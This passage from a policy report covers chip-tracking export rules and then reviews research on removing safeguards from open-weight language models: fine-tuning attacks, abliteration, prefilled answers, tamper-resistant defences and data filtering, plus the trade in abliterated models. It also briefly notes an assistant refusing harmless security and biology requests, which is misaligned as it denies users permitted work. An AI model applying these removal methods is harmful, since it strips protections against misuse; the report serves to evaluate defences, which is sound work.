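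The clause on kill switches is unlikely to reassure a government that distrusts the United States. The exemption for chips inside the United States could add to the suspicion, since only foreign users would have to accept the checks. Open code would help a little. TecnoAndroid reports that the program NVIDIA's customers install for Fleet Intelligence is open source and only reads data from the machine. Customers can therefore inspect what the program does, but this wouldn't show them what the chip's own firmware could do.

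Location checks would also do little to control chips sold legally in China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA later halted its shipments of the H200, the model at issue. If such sales resumed, officials would need to know which Chinese company had the chips, and a timing check could not distinguish an approved buyer from a military supplier in the same city.

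### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the Act in March 2026. It called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gave a different account of NVIDIA's view. He told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had said in technical discussions that NVIDIA could of course track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Foster cosponsors the Act, so he has an interest in presenting it as practical.

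Less than three weeks after the interview, NVIDIA announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. This makes his account more believable, because the company is unlikely to have imposed such checks on its customers if it thought they were impossible.

Foster and the Association may also have had different tests in mind. Software can already locate a cooperative customer's chips, while checks that would work against a smuggler with a laboratory are still largely untested, as the Association warned. But the Act would also accept audits and attestations, which companies can carry out now, so doubts about location signals don't make the whole requirement infeasible.

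Opponents also worry about lost sales. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the Act and two related bills to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. He fears customers will likewise turn to Chinese chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

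The satellite case shows that buyers may design around American controls. It is a weaker argument against the Chip Security Act than against a ban on sales, because under the Act a customer in Japan or Germany could still buy the chip. Huawei's figures are even weaker evidence, because they cover sales inside China, where US export controls had already restricted NVIDIA's best products. They are little help in predicting whether buyers elsewhere would reject a chip because it reports its location.

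Supporters of chip tracking expect it to help American sales. The original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025), argued that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The June text calls for Commerce to recommend such changes but doesn't commit it to making any.

### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major NVIDIA customer, shows why lawmakers don't want to rely on chip companies alone. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. According to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues cite, NVIDIA's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025.

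The order of events doesn't show that NVIDIA's intervention caused the transfer, and a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. By then a scandal over ties between NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive had increased support in Congress for tighter controls.

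Regular location checks could have given investigators evidence of whether Megaspeed's chips had left the places where it was supposed to keep them. That evidence would have been harder to dispute than a customer's assurances. The checks could not have shown who was using the chips remotely, a problem that Commerce's November rule addresses.

Even good location data would have been useful only if someone was willing to act on it. If the data went first to NVIDIA, the company would have had to decide whether to report a major customer. That makes it more serious that the June text dropped the guaranteed reporting duty.

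### Why a maker might weaken a safeguard

A chip designer earns as much from a sale to a shell company as from a sale to an honest buyer. An effective location check reduces sales to shell companies and could also deter honest buyers who dislike the monitoring. The main benefit, keeping advanced chips from a rival's military, goes to the public instead of the company.

Lost sales could easily cost the maker more than the check itself, which IAPS put at less than $10 per chip. At $37,500 a chip, the price in the Russian smuggling case, losing one sale in a thousand would reduce revenue by an average of $37.50 per chip, nearly four times IAPS's upper limit for the check. Nobody knows how many sales, if any, NVIDIA would lose because of tracking.

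Fear of prosecution, reputational damage and harsher laws pushes a company to adopt safeguards. NVIDIA expanded its own checks on 30 November 2026, just before Huang and its head of legal affairs were due to appear before Congress. The company said it aimed to help combat smuggling and diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). NVIDIA may well be sincere, but the timing suggests that political pressure, which could fade, played a part.

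A company could also relax such a policy without announcing it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what will happen to customers who don't comply. NVIDIA could inspect fewer sites or grant more exceptions, and outsiders might not notice for years. DJI's change was easier to see because any affected pilot could discover it by trying to take off.

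NVIDIA has also resisted some legal controls. In 2025 it led a lobbying campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first choice of its AI chips. Congress dropped the measure from that year's defence bill. At the December 2026 hearing, Huang said the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored the measure, asked why NVIDIA had spent $5 million fighting it. Huang replied that he did not know the bill's details.

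Easier exports would give chipmakers a commercial reason to keep the safeguard. If a chip with a working location check needed less paperwork for sale to Malaysia or India, its maker would lose sales by removing the check. DJI received no such reward for its geofencing zones. The benefit would have to depend on how well the check worked, though, or companies would have a reason to install one that satisfied the licensing office but did little else.

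### What a legal duty would change

A legal duty would remove one pressure that DJI faced, the disadvantage of having a safeguard that its competitors lacked. Under the Act, all American designers of covered chips would face the same law, so a customer could not avoid the checks by switching from NVIDIA to AMD. The customer could still switch to Huawei, so the June text would have Commerce assess foreign competition every year.

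If that competition became serious, Commerce could waive the requirements, but only after finding that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its existing powers had failed to deal with the foreign chips, and then give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. DJI could drop its hard blocks without any such procedure.

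Commerce could avoid this procedure by writing a weak rule from the start. The Act would therefore move much of the responsibility for an unpopular safeguard from the company to the department. Commerce has reasons to hesitate, because the administration is promoting exports of American chips and BIS is short of staff. Congress can question officials and demand reports, so it has more influence over Commerce than it had over DJI, but it would have to stay attentive after the scandal that helped the Act advance.

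Companies that broke the rule would violate the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export-control law, and would face its penalties. The penalties give NVIDIA a strong reason to comply, but they have less effect on a shell company in Malaysia that expects to disappear after reselling its chips.

A legal duty wouldn't make it harder to extract a secret key or cheat on an audit. A chip designer that wanted to do the minimum could press the Commerce Department to accept scheduled audits. The law would then prevent the removal of this weak check but wouldn't strengthen it.

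## Laboratory tests of safeguards in open-weight models

Unlike location checks on chips, which depend on a secret key, the refusal training in a downloaded model has no key to protect it. Some researchers have therefore tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to survive changes to the weights or at least be hard to remove. Others have attacked these safeguards to see how long they last.

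Most of the attacks use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Each training step processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly, so the number of steps is a rough measure of the attacker's effort. Testers usually measure harm by either the share of harmful requests that the model answers or its score on questions about a dangerous subject. They also check the model's general ability, because a developer could make any model safe by making it too weak to be useful.

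### TAR and the first test of its durability

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which dates from 2024, is one of the most heavily tested safeguards. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) first suppressed a model's answers on a dangerous subject. They then simulated a short fine-tuning attack, measured how far it had succeeded, and adjusted the model's pre-attack weights to make the next attack less successful. They repeated this 750 times, while also trying to preserve the model's performance on harmless subjects.

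The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, or weights. To measure harm, they used the WMDP benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that test expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for dangerous instructions. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing at random would score about 25%. The team then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

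| Subject | Score without a safeguard | Score with TAR, before attack | Score with TAR, average after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR performed well on average, although it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 percentage points. But four of the 26 biosecurity attacks brought the biosecurity score back to 60% or more, and the most successful reached 68%, close to the unprotected model's score. These four attacks matter more than the average because an attacker can try several methods and keep the best result.

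TAR was also much weaker at protecting refusals than at hiding knowledge. Across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Even before any attack, TAR lowered the model's conversation quality score from 8.1 to 6.3.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked TAR independently in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They report that the 2024 version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. The version published in 2025 claims resistance to hundreds.

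Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original biosecurity attacks, each 1,000 steps long, on the model that TAR's developers had released. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third brought the score back to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random settings, and the best run of each brought the score above 60%.

The testers found the same weakness in RepNoise, another safeguard from 2024. Its developers had reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The developers' software always presented the examples in the same order. When the testers shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, the worst run at two of the three training speeds produced answers about as harmful as an unprotected model's.

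Qi and colleagues concede that such safeguards may still make attacks harder, and suggest that developers make narrower claims. They point to a burglary rating that certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for models would be useful, but a 15-minute delay helps protect a safe because a guard may arrive in that time, and nobody interrupts a person who is altering a downloaded model at home.

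### Wider tests of models and defences

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters under nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models had an added tamper-resistant safeguard. The researchers tried 40 versions of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result among the versions that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

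StrongREJECT, an automated grader, scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened refusals, though much less. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore damage the safeguard without meaning to.

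TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without it. But even before tampering, it also reduced the model's score on the general knowledge test from 0.45 to about 0.18. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of that loss, and wrong answers accounted for the rest.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied them to three models. Two of the defences left the Llama models with very little general knowledge and still failed to prevent high harm scores. Four others barely hindered an attacker on two of the three models.

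The defences did better against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and training data with only 2% harmful examples. After the researchers adjusted its settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harm score of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model, it reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, the scores were 0.82 or higher whatever the settings. Such a defence might help when a few harmful examples slip into a company's training data, but it offers little protection against someone who deliberately collects them.

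*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measured safety and ability every 100 steps during 500-step attacks. It multiplied the two scores so that a safe but useless model would score poorly. TAR came last of eleven models, with a safety score of 0.917 but an ability score of only 0.144.

The safety score is the share of dangerous biology questions that the model got wrong. TAR's score means that the model answered only about 8% correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model probably often failed to give a valid answer, which is consistent with the formatting problem in TamperBench. Its high safety score may therefore reflect damage to the model more than a successful safeguard.

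*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the wider research, reports that developers often said their defences withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked those defences, the best lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. The review also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss appears to be the only frontier open-weight model whose developer published fine-tuning attacks carried out before release.

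### Attacks that need no training

Many of these defences assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tests two well-known attacks that involve no training. One, called abliteration, edits the weights to suppress the internal signal linked to refusal. The other writes the start of the model's answer in a cooperative tone.

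Researchers attacked TAR and a newer safeguard, SEAM, which deters harmful fine-tuning by making it damage the model's general ability. An attacker who doesn't fine-tune the model avoids this damage.

Overall, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from under 10% to between 16% and 96%. The table shows the success rates for abliteration alone on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using three standard sets of harmful requests.

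| Set of requests | Ordinary refusal training, before and after | SEAM, before and after | TAR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13%, 85% | 2%, 73% | 5%, 26% |
| AdvBench | 5%, 97% | 0%, 96% | 4%, 62% |
| HarmBench | 7%, 97% | 1%, 93% | 29%, 33% |

The headline figure of "under 10%" does not hold for TAR on HarmBench, where 29% of requests succeeded before any attack. TAR's post-attack figures are also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. The two tables agree for SEAM.

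The researchers tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as successful if any version produced a harmful answer. This overstates the danger of any one altered copy. With one version chosen in advance, the success rate against SEAM was 84% on AdvBench and 58% on BeaverTails, but only 8% on HarmBench. With ten versions, it was at least 70% on all three, so an attacker would not need many copies to get most of the effect.

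The attack did little damage to the models' general knowledge. On a standard test, the score of the model with ordinary refusal training fell from 68.0% to 67.0%, and SEAM's fell from 63.0% to 61.5%, while TAR's rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. The safeguards themselves had lowered scores far more, by 5 points for SEAM and over 20 for TAR. Lawful users therefore got a lower-quality model because of safeguards that an attacker could remove with almost no further loss of quality.

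Kuo and colleagues propose their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Like TAR, it simulates an attack during training, but the attack is abliteration rather than fine-tuning. Developers can use it alone or add it to another safeguard. The next table shows how often harmful requests from BeaverTails succeeded in a separate experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Safeguard | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
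|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67% |

ART helped against the attack it had simulated and did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both, but two-thirds of harmful requests still succeeded after abliteration. Abliteration succeeded more often in this experiment than in the earlier table, both against TAR (83% instead of 26%) and against SEAM (98% instead of 73%), although the type of attack and the set of requests were the same. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons between experiments.

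On Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. When the researchers combined ART with TAR on that model, these wrong refusals fell from 13.5% to 5%, so the side effects depend on the combination.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reached a similar conclusion with three other models. It tested the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B, a Llama-3.2-1B model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into the model's original training. Manipulating the models' instructions and answers, or the internal activity behind refusals, substantially increased harmful responses. The study recommends that before releasing a model, developers test it against these attacks, which need few resources, as well as against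 fine-tuning.

Training a model against known attacks has the same problem as DJI's patches. Each new version blocks the attacks its makers anticipated, and attackers look for others. ART also does not protect copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Larger models have more to reveal

Most of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, while capable open-weight models can have more than 100 billion. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller test on two larger models, using 64 harmful examples and 30 versions of the attack. Qwen3-32B reached a harm score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller version. Neither larger model resisted the attack better than its smaller version, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

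In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) examined what larger models could do once their safeguards were removed. They tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. For each model, they multiplied its accuracy on questions about a dangerous subject by the share of harmful requests it answered, and called the result "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference in this result with and without safeguards.

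The main fine-tuning test used only 51 harmful requests paired with answers. The gap between a model's harmful capability before and after tampering grew with model size, perhaps partly because larger models know more. Suppose two models each answer 10% of harmful requests before tampering and 90% afterwards. If the smaller one gets 40% of the knowledge questions right, its gap is 0.32 (0.4 × 0.9 minus 0.4 × 0.1). If the larger one gets 80% right, its gap is 0.64. Removing the safeguards therefore releases twice as much harmful capability from the larger model, even though they are equally easy to remove from both.

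A safeguard can become less adequate over time even if it doesn't become weaker. A developer might accept that people can remove refusal training from a small model that knows little about pathogens. The same decision about a much more capable model would carry a greater risk, even if removal took the same number of steps.

### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

Some safeguards, including RepNoise and the version of TAR for dangerous subjects, are meant to go further than refusal training by making the model unlearn dangerous knowledge. But a low test score afterward doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the model may only have lost its usual way of expressing it.

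Qi and colleagues found a simple way to tell whether a safeguard has removed a model's knowledge of a subject or only suppressed it. If the knowledge is gone, training the model on unrelated material should not bring it back. Yet training on 100 harmless examples restored much of a RepNoise-protected model's ability to answer harmful questions. Training a TAR-protected model on text that contained none of the knowledge TAR was supposed to remove largely restored its score on dangerous biology. With an earlier version of TAR, asking the same questions in a chat format raised the model's score from about 25% to more than 45%, without any change to the weights.

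The alternative is to never teach the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of some of them. Their software first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In one version, a second program then read the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection.

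Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects, even though the strict filter must have removed many harmless documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions asked without a list of possible answers.

The team then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The team reports that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as the best safeguards added after training. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge, so they passed the test that TAR and RepNoise had failed. The same text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful material.

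A few dozen examples can be enough to overcome refusal training, because they only have to change how the model responds. To overcome filtering, however, an attacker has to find suitable material on the subject and teach it to the model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether finding the material would be a serious obstacle.

The computing would not be an obstacle for an attacker. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 processors, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor per hour. It used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used in the original training. Casper and colleagues suggest that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Withstanding 10,000 steps is therefore a large improvement over earlier safeguards, but running that many steps is still a small expense for anyone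 with a serious purpose.

The result also comes from the team that built the filter. TAR and RepNoise looked durable in their developers' tests too, but not when other researchers repeated the attacks. There is a better explanation for filtering's success, since the weights should contain little of the removed knowledge, but filtering needs the same independent testing. TamperBench did not include it.

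### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Given the relevant summary, the model answered well despite the gaps in its training. A model connected to a search engine could find such material itself.

Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the supplied information. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the supplied text, all of the safeguards failed. They argue that the model may add little when the text is supplied, because a person who can search for a paper could read it without help. This argument is more convincing for a fact stated in one paper than for a project that requires finding and combining information from many. Casper and colleagues expect that a model trained on the subject would be better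 at such searches, but they know of no direct test on large models.

The team also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching models false information about dangerous biology. This slightly slowed relearning, but did not clearly improve on filtering alone. Some models scored higher on questions about the subject afterwards. The team suspects that the invented documents made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at guessing.

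According to the review by Casper and colleagues, filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering. It does not give lasting protection against general tendencies, such as abusive language or willingness to answer harmful requests, because these do not depend on a separate body of knowledge. This may help explain why SafeLM remained vulnerable in the ICML study despite its safer original training.

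Filtering is harder to apply to cybersecurity than to biology, because finding and repairing a flaw in software takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. A filter that removed this knowledge would also make the model less useful to defenders. In biology, a developer can remove specialised material about dangerous pathogens and keep ordinary school and university biology, though vaccine researchers may miss some of the removed material.

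Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. One implementation tested on gpt-oss was ineffective, and according to the review, developers rarely publish enough detail for others to work out why. In a related 2025 experiment, researchers trained new models on filtered data with the help of an existing model, but the new models had at most 500 million parameters and the attacks on them lasted at most 500 steps.

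The *Deep Ignorance* result also may not apply to much more capable models. The team trained its models only until the unfiltered version got half of the WMDP biology questions right, and did not turn them into chatbots. A larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or work out the missing facts from harmless ones. Developers would have to repeat the filtering and training at that scale to find out, and a mistake in the filter could force them to retrain the model from scratch.

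### Effort and usable help

The testers in these studies are skilled, have good hardware and can try dozens of attacks. They chose these conditions to find the worst case, so their results don't predict how many people would tamper with a model. Someone with a passing harmful idea might give up at the first refusal, but the studies included no such people, so they cannot measure how often refusal training deters careless or impulsive users.

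Making a safeguard take more training steps to remove also hinders only the first person to do the work. Thousands of modified models are already on public platforms, and a person who downloads one needs no more skill than Coptersafe's customers did. Raising the cost of tampering from $10 to $1,000 would reduce misuse much less if one person paid it and shared the modified model publicly than if every user had to pay.

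The measures of harm also may not show how much a tampered model helps. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to answers that are cooperative, specific and convincing, so a confident answer with a dangerous mistake in the procedure could score well. Hossain and colleagues partly address this by rejecting attacks that damage general ability. Without that limit, Qwen3-8B's score on the general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18% as its harm score rose, and a model this impaired might agree to every request without being useful to a criminal.

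Multiple-choice questions test correctness, but a model can sometimes guess the answer without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They removed the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, so their results are more reliable than scores on the full set. Even so, choosing the right fact from a list is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, where practical skill, equipment and materials also matter.

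Dombrowski and colleagues combine a model's willingness to answer harmful requests and its knowledge into one score, but measure the two on different questions. A model could answer every harmful request and do well on the knowledge test, yet give poor advice on the requests that matter most. A model that answered every request and guessed on the knowledge test would still score 0.25, because their formula doesn't correct for lucky guesses.

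A better benchmark would give the model realistic dangerous requests and have experts check the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark, and warn that publishing one could help attackers. Researchers could keep the questions private and share only the scores, but this would make it harder for outsiders to repeat the test. Qi and colleagues discovered the problems with TAR and RepNoise by repeating earlier tests.

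## Modified open-weight models in circulation

Most of the public evidence about altered models outside the laboratory comes from Hugging Face, a widely used website for sharing AI models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating removed safeguards.

### What the count measures

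The count covers entries on one website that carry the label "abliterated" or "uncensored", or the name of a popular tool that automates the removal of safeguards. It doesn't show whether the removal worked, how many people downloaded a model or what they did with it.

The labels can also cover very different changes. In July 2026 Multiverse Computing (2026) announced "uncensored" versions of two models, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, from which it had removed restrictions on politically sensitive topics. It recommended them for journalism and policy research. A model altered to help with computer attacks could carry the same label.

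Some models probably appear more than once, because people often publish the same model in several file formats. If every altered model appeared in four formats, 6,500 entries would represent about 1,600 different models.

On the other hand, the count leaves out unlabelled uploads, uploads to other websites and private copies. It also leaves out commercial services, which can serve any number of customers from one altered model without publishing it.

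Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. Part of this rise may come from the growth of the site and wider use of the label, but making these models has also become much easier. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, said that it used to take a senior specialist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do it.

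### From release to modification

The clearest dates are for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). On 31 August, 17 days later, a Californian startup called Abliteration launched a version without many of the usual safeguards, according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026).

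The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, then published an assessment of the model on 17 September. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published another on 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement |
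|---|---|---|
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 0 |
| Abliteration launches its modified version | 31 August | 17 |
| CAISI publishes its assessment | 17 September | 34 |
| Anthropic publishes its assessment | 29 September | 46 |
| Hugging Face removes one modified version | Early October | About 50 |

The 17 days are an upper limit, because somebody could have made a version earlier without publicizing it. Abliteration also had to prepare a product for sale, which probably took longer than altering the weights. Abliteration's version had been on sale for 17 days when the US government published its assessment of the original.

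By November, Stokel-Walker had found modified versions of two other recent Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek V4.1, as well as GLM-5.3. But one dated interval isn't enough to tell how long modification usually takes.

### A company that sells a model without refusals

Abliteration, founded in 2025, advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Customers use its altered version of GLM-5.3 through a web browser or connect it to their own software. The company runs the model itself and does not offer the altered weights for download, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). Customers therefore don't need the skill to alter the model or the hardware to run it.

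Abliteration keeps its weights private, so it can block requests on its own servers and close users' accounts. Z.ai gave up that control when it published the original model. Abliteration does keep some limits. A spokesperson told Wright that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

The company is also working on preventing violence, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Customers can add their own restrictions through a moderation layer. That may help a business that offers the model to its employees or the public, but it doesn't restrain a customer who wants to cause harm. The service launched without robust identity checks.

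A co-founder called Devon defended the service as a way for defenders to imitate attackers and "move as fast as possible". Security teams do need to reproduce attacks to test their systems, and mainstream models sometimes refuse to help. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Some security firms find altered models useful for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

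Critics worry more about the other customers. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to cause harm. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, expected a grey market of companies selling popular models with their safeguards removed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it "alarming" that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

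Security companies can prove who they are. Anthropic relied on this when it gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build complete cyberattacks by itself. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders' needs therefore don't explain Abliteration's weak identity checks. With stricter checks, Abliteration would lose some sales and might exclude independent researchers who have no employer to vouch for them, but it would still serve most of its stated purpose.

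As of early September 2026, no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to Wright. The Trump administration had introduced a voluntary scheme for checking new models before release, but the scheme exempted open-source models.

### Who can still intervene

Z.ai could publish a safer version of GLM-5.3, but this would not change the copies people already have. A downloaded model runs without an internet connection and needs no permission or updates from its developer. Owners can use it indefinitely and give copies to others. If they switch to a newer model because it is more capable, they can modify that one too.

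The developer of a hosted model has more options. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes how Anthropic screens requests to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. Once a model's weights are public, only other companies can screen requests or shut down accounts, and only for people who use their services.

Sites such as Hugging Face can control which altered models are easy to find. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But, as Stokel-Walker points out, someone can remove a model's safeguards without designing it for any of those purposes. This rule is therefore hard to apply to a model that will attempt almost any task.

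In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised, in the model's name, for offensive cyber operations. A month later, the same uploader still offered another altered version, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models that other people openly advertised for the same use also remained on the site. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed only one. If the company bases removals on how models are described, uploaders can avoid them by choosing milder descriptions. The models left online suggest that it did not apply even this test consistently.

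Taking down modified models could still reduce casual use. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip out safeguards, but considers that different from distributing finished models to everyone. The 2017 market for drone bypasses supports his view, since most pilots wanted a ready-made product. However, as with DJI's old firmware, taking a file off the main site mostly affects people who have not yet downloaded it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the safeguard-removal tool counted in the labels, told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available if platforms such as Hugging Face took down abliterated models.

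NVIDIA, which bought Hugging Face, sells the processors on which people run these models, so it has a commercial interest in keeping the site popular with people who modify models. Its chief executive also wants the United States to develop more open models. NVIDIA has a reputation to protect too, but that may matter more to the company after a serious attack than before one.

Companies that rent out computing power have more influence over the largest models. Running an altered GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Most individuals would have to rent machines from a cloud provider or pay a service such as Abliteration. Either could check customers' identities and cut off those it caught breaking its rules. Detecting an altered model would be harder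 for the cloud provider, which would have to inspect what its customers run.

This control weakens as smaller models become more capable. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's model, used public information to combine two known flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. An attacker who can run such a model on privately owned equipment doesn't need a cloud provider.

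### The case for publishing weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, according to CBS News. Businesses and researchers can run these models on their own machines, adapt them and combine them, usually for less than a closed model would cost.

Open models also have a political justification. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told MIT Technology Review that the clearest reason for them was to prevent a mass concentration of power. Weidmann makes a similar objection to safeguards, that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable. Seger's argument strongly supports letting many people own and adapt capable models, but it less obviously requires every model to be open, including one that can write cyberattacks.

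Research depends on open weights too. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Rambhatla, one of the researchers behind TamperBench, calls open models "essential to AI research and accountability" and adds that their weaknesses may not be unique to them. Outside researchers could repeat the attacks on TAR and RepNoise only because they could download the protected models. If a company had kept the weights private, the public might have had only the company's claims about how durable the safeguards were.

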